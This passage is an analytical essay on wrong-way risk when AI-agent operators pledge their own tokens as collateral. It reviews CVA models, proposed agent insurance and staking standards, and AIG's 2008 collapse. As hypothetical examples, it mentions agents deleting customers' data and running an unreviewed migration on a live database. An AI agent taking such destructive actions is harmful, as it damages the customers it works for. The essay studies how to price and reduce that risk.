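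Their model fits specific wrong-way risk at an agent operator better than Frye's does because it allows a jump of size d at the moment of failure. It doesn't provide a value for d.

### Linking default to market conditions

Most of the other models were also built to calculate a credit valuation adjustment, or CVA. This is the amount a dealer takes off the value of its contracts because the other side may default before paying. It is an average, like the $7.0 million above:

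CVA = average of (amount owed at default, or zero if there is no default before the contract ends).

This average goes up if the counterparty tends to default when it owes a lot. Hull and White (2012), in *CVA and Wrong-Way Risk*, proposed a simple way to include this effect. Dealers already simulate thousands of possible paths for interest rates, exchange rates and other market variables. Hull and White let the counterparty's hazard rate, its chance of defaulting in the next short period, depend on those variables. In an oil swap with an airline, for example, the hazard rate might rise on paths where oil becomes expensive. They tested the method on portfolios of 25 instruments that depended on five market variables.

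The method conveniently lets the dealer keep its existing simulation, but it can produce a surprisingly small effect. Ghamami and Goldberg (2014), in *Stochastic Intensity Models of Wrong Way Risk*, showed that in this class of models the CVA with wrong-way risk need not be higher than the CVA with independence. This is partly because the dealer has to calibrate the hazard rates to the default probabilities it started with. Vrins (2016), in *Wrong-Way Risk Models*, compared several methods on interest-rate contracts and found that correlation mattered much less in models with a random hazard rate than in the alternatives. One reason is that market conditions in these models change only the probability of default, and a separate random draw still determines whether default happens.

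The direction of cause and effect is also a problem for agents. In Hull and White's model, market conditions make default more likely. That could describe an operator that earns its income from crypto traders and gradually weakens as the crypto market falls. It poorly describes an agent that deletes its customers' data on an ordinary day and causes the operator's token to crash. An underwriter that used only this model could wrongly conclude that wrong-way risk was negligible, because the model can't represent a failure that causes the token's price to fall.

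### Weighting a crisis by its probability

Turlakov (2012), in *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments*, argues that correlations between credit and other markets are too unstable to rely on. The correlation between credit spreads and government interest rates, for instance, changes sign over the economic cycle. Turlakov, who worked on CVA at the bank WestLB, prefers to describe the crisis explicitly. The dealer calculates what it would be owed in normal conditions and in the crisis, and then takes a weighted average:

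expected exposure = P × exposure in the crisis + (1 − P) × normal exposure.

Here P is the chance that the crisis is happening, given that the counterparty has defaulted. Turlakov writes it as λ times the crisis's ordinary probability. The factor λ is 1 if the default is unrelated to the crisis, and larger if the two are more closely linked.

One example is a ten-year interest-rate swap in a country whose government might default, which would push interest rates up by five percentage points. Including this scenario raised the CVA from 7.8 to 12.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a year. The increase came from adding a crisis that the original model had left out, not from any special link between the company and its government, because Turlakov had set λ to 1. In a second example, a Brazilian currency swap, including a 40% devaluation raised the CVA only from 82 to 87 basis points.

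For the underwriter with two kinds of failure, the crisis has a 1% chance in any year but makes up one in eleven failures, or about 9.1%, so λ is about 9. If the underwriter assumed λ was 1, it would expect an average fall in collateral of 0.6% when a failure occurred. With the right λ, it gets 5.5%, the same average as before. This figure is useful for working out the average cost of the falls, but to size the reserve, the underwriter has to look at the crisis alone, where the loss is $100 million and the collateral falls 60%.

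Turlakov suggests choosing λ by sorting counterparties into low, medium and high risk, with values of 1, 10 and 100, because calibrating any such model to a large portfolio is nearly impossible. The factor of ten between neighbouring groups shows how rough these judgements are. The dealer also has to think of the right crisis to model.

Price data from a past crisis is not a good substitute for a scenario. The Basel III rules require banks to calibrate their exposure models to a period of stress, partly to capture general wrong-way risk. Pykhtin (2012), in *General wrong-way risk and stress calibration of exposure*, argues that stress calibration doesn't address the problem adequately, and gives simple examples in which it severely overstates exposure in both calm and stressed periods. More volatile prices can make a model more cautious without making price falls coincide with defaults in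 the model. For an agent reserve, a period of volatile token prices unrelated to agent failures would be a poor guide to d.

### When nobody knows how the risks are linked

Sometimes an underwriter has reasonable data on losses and on collateral prices but doesn't know how the two are related. *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in CVA Calculation* (Glasserman and Yang, 2015) gives a method for this situation, which keeps the two separate distributions fixed and searches for the relationship between them that would cost the most.

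A year's possible losses can be represented by 100 slips of paper: 89 blank, ten marked $10 million and one marked $100 million. A second pile represents falls in the collateral's value, with 99 slips marked "no fall" and one marked "60%". The underwriter knows what is in each pile but not how the slips pair up. If the pairing is random, the $100 million loss coincides with the 60% fall one time in a hundred. In the worst pairing, they always coincide. For the reserve of $105.8 million, the average annual shortfall is about $5,770 with random pairing and $577,000 with the worst pairing.

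A realistic problem has far too many slips to pair by hand. Glasserman and Yang let a computer choose a probability P(i, j) for each combination of a market path i and a default date j. If C(i, j) is the loss from that combination, the computer solves

maximise the sum of C(i, j) × P(i, j),

subject to the condition that the probabilities still add up to the original total for each path and each date. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The dealer can reuse the market paths it has already simulated.

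In the currency example, the worst-case CVA was more than six times the CVA assuming independence. A Gaussian copula, a common method that links two distributions through a single correlation, gave a much lower CVA than the worst case, even with a correlation of 1. A dealer that chose that setting to be safe would therefore have underestimated the worst case.

The worst case may also be implausible, so Glasserman and Yang add a penalty for moving away from independence, controlled by a number θ. When θ is zero, the method gives the independent answer, and as θ grows, it approaches the worst case. In one example from their simpler account, *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in Measuring Counterparty Risk* (2015), the result rises from $11,241 with independence to $62,659 when θ is 20, more than five times as much. The standard Basel III method that they describe assumes independence and multiplies the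 result by 1.4 to allow for several sources of error.

Choosing θ takes judgement. Glasserman and Yang suggest checking it against observable data, such as the correlation between an exchange rate and the cost of insuring the counterparty's debt. A new agent operator usually has no traded debt to check against.

A bigger limitation for agents is that the method can only pair losses with price falls already in the price model. Suppose the operator's token has never fallen more than 30% in a year, because the operator's agents have never failed badly. Even the worst pairing combines the $100 million loss with a 30% fall, giving a reserve of $143 million. If the first serious failure cuts the token's price by 60%, the reserve will be worth $57 million. The underwriter has to add the larger fall to the price model before the method can account for it.

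An underwriter that mainly wants to stay solvent can use a cruder bound that needs no computer. Suppose losses exceed $100 million in at most 0.5% of years, and the reserve's assets fall more than 60% in at most 0.5% of years. A reserve of $250 million can fall short only if one or both of these happen, so it falls short in at most 1% of years, however the two are linked. The reserve may be much too large if the worst losses and worst falls rarely coincide.

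The solvency condition also implies that a reserve of V that must pay a loss of L fails if its assets fall by more than 1 − L/V. For a $100 million loss, a reserve of $125 million fails if its assets fall by more than 20%, which is slightly less than AIXBT's token lost in a day. A reserve of $150 million fails if they fall by more than 33%, so one holding CrowdStrike's shares would have failed at their low. A reserve of $500 million can survive a fall of 80%, but it would still have failed if it had held the token behind TerraUSD. This comparison requires a judgment about whether the asset could plausibly fall that far, but not an estimate of the probability.

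### What underwriters can't yet estimate for agents

Frye lacked an estimate of one important input, q. Someone who wants to apply these models to agents lacks nearly all of them.

The chance of a common failure is probably the hardest to estimate. Brigo points out that a single firm defaults only once, so nobody can measure its chance of default from its own history. Banks often use the average for companies with the same credit rating instead, but there is no equivalent group of agents with a long record. The number of customers who would fail together is also unknown. These gaps affect both p and λ.

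There is a little more evidence on d, but it is mixed. CrowdStrike's shares and AIXBT's token fell sharply, while Lobstar Wilde's token rose. These cases involve different assets and different failures, and none was a common failure of AI agents, so an average of the three would mean very little. The share of a claim that victims would eventually recover from a failed operator is equally uncertain.

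Other inputs are easier to estimate. An operator with good logs can tell roughly how often its agents make ordinary mistakes and what those mistakes cost. An underwriter can also limit some of the unknowns by contract. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $100,000 each, it can't owe more than $100 million in claims, provided that courts uphold the limits. If it holds $100 million in short-term government debt, d is close to zero, and the insurer can pay whatever p, q and λ turn out to be.

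The obstacle to holding a safe reserve is its cost. If the insurer could earn five percentage points more by investing the $100 million elsewhere, the reserve costs it $5 million a year, while expected claims in the example with two kinds of failure are only $2 million a year. Customers would have to pay for both, and many would probably refuse. An operator can avoid most of this expense by pledging tokens it has already issued, so the assets with the least predictable d are the most tempting to use.

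## Collateral and stake in proposed agent payment systems

Several groups have proposed payment systems in which an agent's operator, or an insurer acting for it, locks up collateral before the agent can handle a customer's money. Most of these systems run on blockchains, where a program can hold the collateral and release it without waiting for a court, which would remove much of the delay in claiming it. The designers have given less attention to what the collateral would be worth after the agent fails.

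### From request to payout in the Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, sets out each step of a job. A customer, or an assistant agent acting for one, describes the task and proposes a fee. In a currency exchange example, the customer offers $0.50 to have $10 exchanged and the provider asks for $2. Once they agree, both sign terms that set the test for success, the deadlines and the period for filing claims. Every later step must refer to the signed version, so neither side can produce different terms after a dispute begins.

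In the example, the $2 fee goes into escrow until an evaluator has checked the work. Escrow can't protect the $10 principal, so the provider asks an underwriter to cover it. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral. If the customer pays the premium and the provider locks $1 in a collateral vault, the system can release the $10. An assistant agent can't approve the release alone; the customer or the underwriter must sign too. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the customer must formally accept the whole risk before the job can go ahead.

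The provider exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt as evidence. If the evaluator is satisfied, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the customer gets the fee back and files a claim, and the underwriter pays the loss up to the policy limit. The system also takes the provider's collateral, a penalty known as slashing, to offset the underwriter's payment. If the whole $10 is lost, the underwriter pays $10 and recovers $1. It has already collected $0.20, so its net loss is $8.80.

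The collateral therefore protects the underwriter first. A customer whose provider pledged a worthless token still has a claim on the underwriter for the full loss, and bears a loss only if the underwriter runs out of money. The standard lets the underwriter keep capital for claims in a separate vault but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify which assets a provider may pledge. Hua and colleagues left pricing and underwriting decisions to each market, and Chandler Fang, a coauthor, described the work to Lichtenberg as a first step.

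### How the simulated underwriter sets its terms

To test the standard, Hua and colleagues simulated an underwriter with a simple pricing rule. For a job with principal M and an estimated chance of failure p, the collateral is

D = σ(p)M, where σ(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − m))),

and the premium is

p(1 − σ(p))M(1 + λ).

σ(p) is the share of the principal that the provider has to post. It follows an S-shaped curve from near zero for safe jobs to near one for very risky ones. The midpoint m is the chance of failure at which the provider posts half, and s controls how steeply the curve rises. The premium is the chance of failure times the loss that the collateral doesn't cover, increased by a markup λ, called the loading, for capital, costs and profit.

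If the collateral curve has a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10, a $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure needs $378 of collateral and a premium of $93 before loading. At a 40% chance of failure, the collateral rises to $881 and the premium drops to $48. The riskiest jobs have low premiums because the provider is supposed to bear most of the loss.

The simulation ran 5,000 jobs with a median size of about $55 and an average failure chance of 15%. Customers judged each provider by a sample of 100 past jobs and bought cover if they expected to lose more than the premium. The share of providers that posted collateral fell from 90% when the amount was negligible to 10% when it equalled the principal.

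When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and added no loading to the premium, cover reduced customers' average losses by 61%. At a loading of 1, which doubles the premium, the reduction was only 24%, because the share of jobs with cover fell from 45% to 13%. The underwriter's final wallet balance was −1,412 with no loading and 3,419 with a loading of 0.1. The highest final balance was 9,431, with a loading of 0.6.

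Hua and colleagues interpret the −1,412 as evidence that a break-even premium can't cover the largest losses. It may be bad luck, since a premium without loading equals the expected payout, so the underwriter should break even on average. Their practical conclusion still holds, because an underwriter that starts with no capital and only breaks even on average will often become insolvent.

The worst results came from false negatives, where the underwriter mistakes risky jobs for safe ones. When it missed all the risk and raised no false alarms, it estimated p as zero for every job and charged nothing. Customers took cover on 82% of jobs, and the wallet fell to −67,483. The simulation keeps paying claims after the wallet goes below zero, so customers seemed best protected when the underwriter underestimated risk, with losses down by as much as 91%. Real customers would have stopped receiving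 money long before the wallet fell that far.

### The premium when collateral falls

The simulated underwriter is safer than a real one because the simulation assumes that slashed collateral always pays out its full original value and that jobs fail at random, independently of one another. The first assumption is easy to relax, but Hua and colleagues kept it. The figures in this part are new calculations from their formulas.

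If collateral loses a fraction d of its value when the job fails, the underwriter recovers σM(1 − d) instead of σM. Its break-even premium rises from p(1 − σ)M to p(1 − σ + dσ)M. Dividing the second by the first gives

1 + dσ / (1 − σ).

For a $1,000 job with the same midpoint and steepness and a fall of 60%, the premiums are:

| Chance of failure | Collateral posted | Break-even premium, no fall | Break-even premium, 60% fall | Ratio |
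|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $41 | $46 | 1.13 |
| 15% | $378 | $93 | $127 | 1.36 |
| 20% | $500 | $100 | $160 | 1.60 |
| 40% | $881 | $48 | $259 | 5.43 |

The error is largest where the underwriter asks for the most collateral. On the riskiest job, it expects to lose $119 if the agent fails but loses $648. A loading of 1, the highest in the simulation, would cover the difference only for jobs that have up to about a 25% chance of failing.

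The underwriter could instead ask for more collateral. To be left with $881 after a 60% fall, it would need $2,202, more than twice the money the customer entrusts to the agent. Few providers would agree to that if they are as reluctant as the simulation suggests. Cash or short-term government debt would avoid the fall in value but tie up $881 of the provider's money.

A 60% fall in the collateral's price is implausible when an agent loses $55 on a job that nobody else hears about. Ordinary failures probably don't affect the price, so the original premium may be about right for them. A fall is more likely when a failure is large or affects many customers, and in those cases the failures aren't independent either.

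Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 jobs of $1,000, each with a 15% chance of failure, and adds a loading of 0.6. It collects about $149,000 in premiums and expects to pay about $93,000. If a shared fault makes 500 jobs fail, it is about $162,000 short even if the collateral keeps its value. If the collateral also loses 60% of its value, the shortfall is about $275,000. Most of that shortfall comes from the number of simultaneous failures, but the fall in collateral accounts for about $113,000 of it.

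### Insurers that post stake for agents

In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2026) propose that a specialist insurer post collateral for the agent, usually called stake when a blockchain program can seize it for misconduct. The insurer charges the agent a premium and may also take a smaller deposit as a deductible. In return for cover, the agent gives the insurer private access to its logs, so the agent can prove what it did without publishing sensitive data.

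A harmed user files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer checks the logs and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the user can escalate by posting a further bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier then decides. If the user wins, compensation comes from the insurer's stake and possibly the agent's deposit. The threat of escalation is supposed to make insurers pay valid claims promptly, so that the expensive verifier is rarely needed.

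Hu and Chen prove that this works under three conditions:

Access to justice: 2L + B > F

Solvency: insurer's stake ≥ L

Deterrence: agent's deposit + value of its future business > G

L is the user's loss, B is the bond each side posts in a dispute, F is the verifier's fee, and G is what the agent gains by misbehaving. If the conditions hold, there is an equilibrium in which the agent behaves honestly, the insurer pays valid claims and rejects invalid ones, and users escalate only valid claims. In an equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The proof also assumes the verifier never makes a mistake.

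The first condition seems slightly too generous. A user who escalates and wins recovers the loss once and ends up with B − F, compared with −L if they drop the claim, so escalation is worthwhile only if L + B > F. With a loss (L) of $100, a bond (B) of $50 and a fee (F) of $180, Hu and Chen's condition holds, but the user would do better to drop the claim. Small losses might therefore go unpaid even if the stake is sound.

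The solvency condition compares the stake's value before the failure with the loss after it. Allowing for a fall at failure, it becomes

stake × (1 − d) ≥ L.

To cover a $10,000 loss after its collateral falls by 60%, the insurer needs a stake of $25,000. If one stake backs several agents and n of them fail together, each causing a loss of L, the stake must still be worth at least nL after the fall. Twenty agents with losses of $10,000 each would need a shared stake of $500,000. A shared stake of $25,000 would leave $10,000 after the fall, or $500 for each user.

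A fall in the stake can also weaken the insurer's reason to be honest. Suppose the loss and the stake are both $10,000, the agent's deposit is $1,000, the bond is $500 and the verifier's fee is $800. Paying a valid claim costs the insurer $9,000 after it takes the deposit. Refusing and losing the dispute costs it $11,300, plus damage to its reputation, so it pays. If the stake has fallen by 60% and users can't reach the insurer's other assets, refusing costs only $5,300 before reputational damage. The insurer then does better to refuse unless that damage is worth more than $3,700. Hu and Chen's proof excludes this case by assuming solvency.

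Their model covers one agent and one transaction. They acknowledge the gap, and in their research agenda they call for portfolio models of correlated failures caused by shared base models and common weaknesses such as prompt injection. Such models matter more under the layered structure they propose. One insurer might certify an agent's resistance to manipulation and another its financial limits. A master insurer would treat an agent with both certificates as less risky and post the final stake. But the insurers may themselves be AI agents, and if they run on the same model as the agent they check, they may miss a flaw they share with it.

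### What agent systems accept as stake in 2026

The systems already in use are much simpler than these proposals. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, reached the main network on 29 January 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). One of its registries records checks of an agent's work by validators, who may re-run a job with their own stake at risk. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) does not specify an asset for that stake and leaves rewards and slashing to each validation service. The stake is meant to keep validators honest, so an agent can register without pledging anything to its customers.

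*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft payment standard from the agent platform Virtuals and the Ethereum Foundation, specifies an escrow that holds the customer's fee in a single token and refunds it if the evaluator rejects the work. The provider posts no stake. In one example, an optional add-on passes the customer's capital to an agent that will swap it for another token. If the evaluator rejects the job, the customer gets the fee back and the provider gets back any tokens it deposited, but the example includes no step that returns the customer's capital.

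Another draft, *ERC-8210*, would let a provider lock its own capital against a particular job and give the customer a standard way to claim it. Its proposers note that Ethereum has no such standard. According to an *ERC-8210* progress update (2026), they had built part of a second version by July 2026, but the editors had not yet approved the specification.

In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer describes AgentChain, a project in which the customer pays into escrow in the dollar stablecoin USDC and the agent doing the work locks collateral. Anyone watching can dispute the result, and the winner of the dispute collects both sides' bonds. This reward gives people a reason to look for errors, but it may go to someone other than the customer who lost money.

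People who hold ether or other tokens can pledge them through EigenLayer to back outside services, a practice called restaking. They usually delegate the technical work to an operator. Restaking held $6.81 billion on 25 November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained*. Slashing, which takes pledged tokens as a penalty, began on 17 April 2025, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17*. At first it could not compensate anyone because the system always burned or locked the money it took, according to the EigenLayer Protocol Council's *Protocol Council Evaluation*, which reviewed a change that would let services redirect that money.

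Services on EigenLayer can now choose to send slashed stake to a recipient they name in advance. EigenCloud's *Redistribution* lists insurance and reimbursing users among the uses for this stake. The stake can be any token in Ethereum's common ERC-20 format, including tokens the services issue and liquid staking tokens, which represent ether staked elsewhere. Ether itself and EigenLayer's own token, EIGEN, are not yet eligible.

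Wrong-way risk is mainly general for a liquid staking token but specific for a service's own token. A service could meet EigenLayer's rules with collateral it issued itself, much as the crypto lender Aave long relied on its own token as a backstop.

| System | What the provider or its backers pledge | Who receives it after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Risk Standard | Collateral in an unspecified asset | The underwriter, to offset the claim it pays |
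| ERC-8004 | Whatever a validation service requires of its validators | Depends on the service |
| ERC-8183 | Nothing; the escrow holds the customer's fee | The customer gets the fee back |
| ERC-8210 (draft) | The provider's own capital | The customer, after a successful claim |
| AgentChain | The agent's collateral | The winner of the dispute |
| EigenLayer | ERC-20 tokens, including services' own | A recipient the service names in advance |

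There is no well-documented case of slashed stake compensating someone harmed by an AI agent. The best-known allegation of misused redistribution on EigenLayer's forum is *EigenYields Yield AVS slashed ~250M on March 29, 2026* (2026), in which a delegator claims that the operator EigenYields created its own service and slashed its delegators' tokens to move them into its own vaults. The delegator, who had about $3,570 with the operator, tried to withdraw in May and received almost nothing. EigenYields replied that it had announced the move on 13 April, about two weeks after the reported date of the slashing, and that delegators could withdraw from 12 May.

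EigenCloud warns that redistribution makes stolen keys more dangerous, because a thief can keep money that the system would previously have burned. In June 2026 the council approved a seven-day delay before anyone can collect slashed funds, and mcurtis (2026), in *Protocol Council Evaluation*, mentions recent security incidents as a reason. The delay gives a service time to stop a theft, but a genuine victim also has to wait, and the stake can lose more value in the meantime.

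### Estimating the loss from an agent's log

All of these systems need an estimate of what a failure would cost. Hua and colleagues regard risk modelling as the main obstacle to their standard. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the cost from the agent's trace, the log of its tool use and actions. The same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another, so the paper prices each combination of customer, task and trace.

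Their program first classifies each action, for example as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores how hard the action is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the harm. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so reading a file adds no risk however uncertain the agent was. The program combines the action scores into a chance of failure, giving extra weight to the most dangerous actions, and adds the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy:

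expected claim = chance of failure × attribution score × insured share × average payout.

The payout is the loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit. The insured share is the part of the loss that the customer has not agreed to bear.

In one example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs a migration on a live customer database. Six of its ten actions only read files. Nearly all the risk comes from the migration, which overwrites real records without a trial run. With $29,200 at stake and a 22.1% chance of failure, the expected loss is $6,453. An underwriter uses the expected loss to set the premium, but sizes the reserve using the loss if the failure happens, so L is $29,200. If the reserve's assets would fall by 60% when the agent fails, the reserve has to start with $73,000 to cover that loss.

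Xu and colleagues calculate that an underwriter using a rule like the Agentic Risk Standard's would charge about $3,732 for this job, which is less than the expected loss, and they treat this as underpricing. But the standard's premium is meant to be lower, because the provider's collateral covers part of each loss. The criticism is fully justified only if the collateral becomes worthless, and partly if it loses some of its value.

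The evidence that traces predict losses is mixed. In a simulated portfolio, adding trace and customer data reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the simulation generated each action's risk scores from the true chance of failure plus a little noise, so the traces were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The dollar amounts come from assumed scenarios anchored to 31 public cases, since insurers have no closed claims to share. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

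Better estimates for each job also don't solve the problem of failures that hit many customers at once. Suppose the average claim per customer is $1,000 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update harms everyone and raises the average to $50,000. The overall average is then $1,490 a year. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average claim can't fall below about $4,900, however many customers the insurer adds. They conclude that such failures need separate limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public support.

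In the simulations, the insurer became insolvent even with trace data when its premiums included no explicit charge for the worst losses. Adding a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of losses raised the solvency rate to 79.8% at the highest setting, but fewer customers bought cover. The simulated insurer had no capital apart from its premiums, so a real insurer with a reserve would do better.

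The trace can also help reduce L before a claim arises. On 1,000 real coding traces, a rule that called for a review when the expected saving exceeded the review's cost reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, while sending about 19% of tasks for review. In the database example, the rule would have stopped the agent just before the migration, preventing the loss without any assumption about how far collateral might fall.

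### What stake can do when it pays poorly

A stake can discourage failures even if it would pay the victim little after one. Hu and Chen's deterrence condition depends on how much the agent's owner loses, which can be more than the victim receives. Suppose an operator pledges $100,000 of its own token and a failure halves the price. Slashing gives the victim $50,000, but the operator is $100,000 worse off than if the agent had worked properly.

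Half of that loss would have happened without the pledge, because the operator would have held the token anyway. A pledge of $100,000 in government debt would add more to the deterrent and pay the victim more. But many young companies have tokens and little cash, and pledging the tokens at least stops them from selling before bad news comes out. An operator that bets against its own token elsewhere could avoid much of the penalty.

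Stake deters an operator from stealing a customer's money more directly than it prevents mistakes, such as an agent deleting a database. Stake can reduce mistakes only by giving the operator a reason to take more care. Suppose $20,000 of testing would lower the annual chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%. The testing would save the operator an expected $30,000 if it had $1 million at stake, but only $3,000 if it had $100,000, so only the larger stake would justify the expense. If an insurer posts most of the stake, the operator may have little reason to pay for testing unless the insurer raises the premium or requires the tests.

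In Hua and colleagues' simulation, collateral requirements prevented roughly 15–20% of failures because some providers refused to post collateral and some of those jobs never took place. A provider's chance of failure was the same whether or not it had posted collateral. Riskier jobs required more collateral, so they were more likely to be lost, but some jobs that would have succeeded were lost too.

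The deterrent effect of collateral depends on how costly providers find it to lock up, and the collateral doesn't have to hold its value afterwards. An underwriter could therefore require operators to stake their own tokens as a deterrent, but value those tokens at zero when calculating how much it can pay.

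## AIG in 2008: collateral promised on demand

The systems proposed for AI agents lock up collateral before a job begins. American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurer with over $1 trillion in assets, instead posted little or no collateral when it sold protection against losses on mortgage debt. It promised to add cash later if the debt fell in price or its own credit weakened. In September 2008 it ran out of cash to add, and the US government rescued it.

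### What AIG had promised

A subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, made the promises, and the parent company guaranteed them. The subsidiary sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a borrower fails to pay. The swaps that ruined AIG covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of mortgage bonds and other loans divided into layers, with the lowest layers absorbing losses first. AIG covered the safest layer, which would lose money only after layers with the top credit rating, AAA, had done so. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) reports that AIG designed the swaps so that its model showed no loss with 99.85% confidence.

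AIG's model covered defaults, but AIG could owe collateral long before anyone defaulted. The amount depended on AIG's credit rating, the CDO's rating and the CDO's market price. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the rescue for Congress, found that the model did not account for how much collateral AIG would owe if the mortgage market collapsed.

An AIG email in the *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010), which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) compiled, makes it possible to reconstruct a typical call:

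collateral owed = size of contract × (100% − price − threshold).

The threshold was a fall in price that the buyer agreed to tolerate. In September 2007 the French bank Société Générale had a $422 million contract with a threshold of 8%. It priced the CDO at 82.5% of face value and asked for $40 million, or 9.5% of the contract. AIG replied with a price of 96.5%, at which it would have owed nothing, and suggested settling at 87.5%, at which it would have posted about $19 million. Other contracts had rating triggers, which require collateral once a credit rating falls to a certain level. On about $1 billion of business with the Dutch bank Rabobank, AIG had to post collateral only if its rating fell to A1 or A+.

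The CDO swaps totaled about $78 billion at the end of 2007, roughly 3% of the subsidiary's derivatives. Its losses came from 125 of its 44,000 contracts. AIG had stopped selling swaps on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in December 2005 because it thought lending standards had slipped. But it barely hedged the swaps it had already sold, and the managers of some CDOs kept replacing older mortgages with newer, worse ones.

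### Calls and disputes, July 2007 to August 2008

On 27 July 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs asked AIG for $1.8 billion in collateral. According to an internal Goldman email that the FCIC (2010) released, the call resulted from a "massive remarking" of the CDOs ahead of all other dealers. An AIG executive, Andrew Forster, said the call had "hit out of the blue". Goldman soon cut the call to $1.2 billion, because it had used buyers' prices instead of the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices. On 10 August AIG posted $450 million under a side letter in which both companies kept their right to dispute the amount.

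Hardly anyone was trading these CDOs, so each side could defend a very different price. In November Goldman valued one of them, Sherwood Funding, at 60% of face value. Morgan Stanley valued it at 90%, and AIG, using its own model, valued it at 100%. AIG also had a reason to avoid finding out the market price. Forster said on a recorded call that if AIG bought such bonds at 90%, its accountants would make it value the rest of its positions the same way.

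By 2 November Goldman wanted another $2.8 billion. AIG paid $1.55 billion on 23 November, then demanded it back a week later, and Goldman refused. AIG resisted other buyers more successfully. Société Générale, relying on Goldman for many of its prices, asked for $1.7 billion in mid-November but held only $19 million at the end of the year. Goldman, which had pressed hardest, then held 89% of all the collateral AIG had posted on these swaps, although it had bought only about 27% of them.

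Goldman's prices turned out to be closer to where the market went, although Goldman stood to benefit from a low valuation and Forster had heard rumours that it was marking down assets to hurt competitors. By the end of September 2008, AIG had recorded losses of $33 billion, about 46% of the face value of a portfolio that was by then $72 billion.

The disputes and losses also damaged AIG's rating. In February 2008 the rating agency S&P gave AIG a negative outlook because of concerns about how AIG valued the swaps. S&P cut the rating in May, largely because of a further $5.9 billion loss on them. AIG and Goldman did not agree to use outside prices until 26 June, eleven months after the first collateral call, and this closed only part of the gap.

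### The downgrades of September 2008

AIG's schedules in the FCIC timeline show how quickly the position then worsened. The figures are running totals, so the amount demanded includes collateral AIG had already posted.

| Date in 2008 | Total demanded | Total posted | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8bn | $13.2bn | 84% |
| 31 July | $19.3bn | $14.4bn | 74% |
| 31 August | $22.2bn | $17.5bn | 79% |
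| 12 September | $23.4bn | $18.9bn | 81% |
| 15 September | $32.0bn | $19.6bn | 61% |
| 16 September | $33.9bn | $22.4bn | 66% |

On Friday 12 September, AIG had about $9 billion in cash. The FCIC's *September 2008* describes AIG's managers as almost certain that the cash would not last another week. Lenders were also refusing to renew the company's short-term loans. On Monday 15 September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. S&P cut its rating by three notches to A−.

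Demands for collateral rose by $8.6 billion between the Friday and the Monday. Société Générale accounted for $5.6 billion of that, as its total went from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Goldman, which had already collected large sums, demanded only $1.1 billion more. CDO prices are unlikely to have fallen far enough over a weekend to explain the increase, so rating triggers probably caused most of it.

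On 16 September the Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion in return for 79.9% of AIG's shares. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other. AIG soon drew about $61 billion, according to the House Oversight Committee (2012). Collateral calls continued after the loan. The collateral Goldman held rose from $7.6 billion on 16 September to $10.7 billion on 6 November, and Goldman was asking for $1.8 billion more.

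The New York Fed ended most of the collateral calls in November by creating a company called Maiden Lane III, which bought the CDOs from AIG's customers so that they would cancel the swaps. The deal covered $62.1 billion of swaps. The customers kept $35 billion of collateral and received about $27 billion for the CDOs, so they recovered full face value. Goldman kept $8.4 billion of collateral and received $5.6 billion, which settled about $13.9 billion of swaps.

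The bailout's special inspector general, SIGTARP, criticised this outcome. Its report, *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* (2009), concluded that the assistance "effectively transferred tens of billions of dollars" from the government to AIG's customers (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2009, in *TARP Watchdog*). It also found that the New York Fed had made only limited efforts to win concessions (O'Hara, 2009, in *TARP Watchdog*), although one customer was willing to accept less. Goldman Sachs responded that it owed its own clients the full amount on matching contracts, so any discount would have been a loss. The New York Fed also had little time to bargain, because it believed another downgrade would probably bankrupt AIG.

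### Cash from securities lending

AIG also faced calls from banks and brokers that had given it cash to borrow its life insurance companies' bonds. An insurer normally puts this cash into very safe, short-term assets because the borrowers can return the bonds and ask for their money back at short notice. From late 2005, AIG invested much of it in mortgage securities to earn more. At the programme's height in 2007, the US pool held $76 billion, 60% of it in mortgage securities.

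When borrowers began to doubt AIG, they first replaced loans of 30 or 90 days with loans as short as one night, and then asked for their cash back. AIG couldn't easily sell the mortgage securities to repay them. About $40 billion of these securities were worth only $23.5 billion by the end of September 2008. To keep some borrowers, AIG accepted cash worth only 90% of the bonds it lent, which reduced the cash coming in when it needed more to make repayments.

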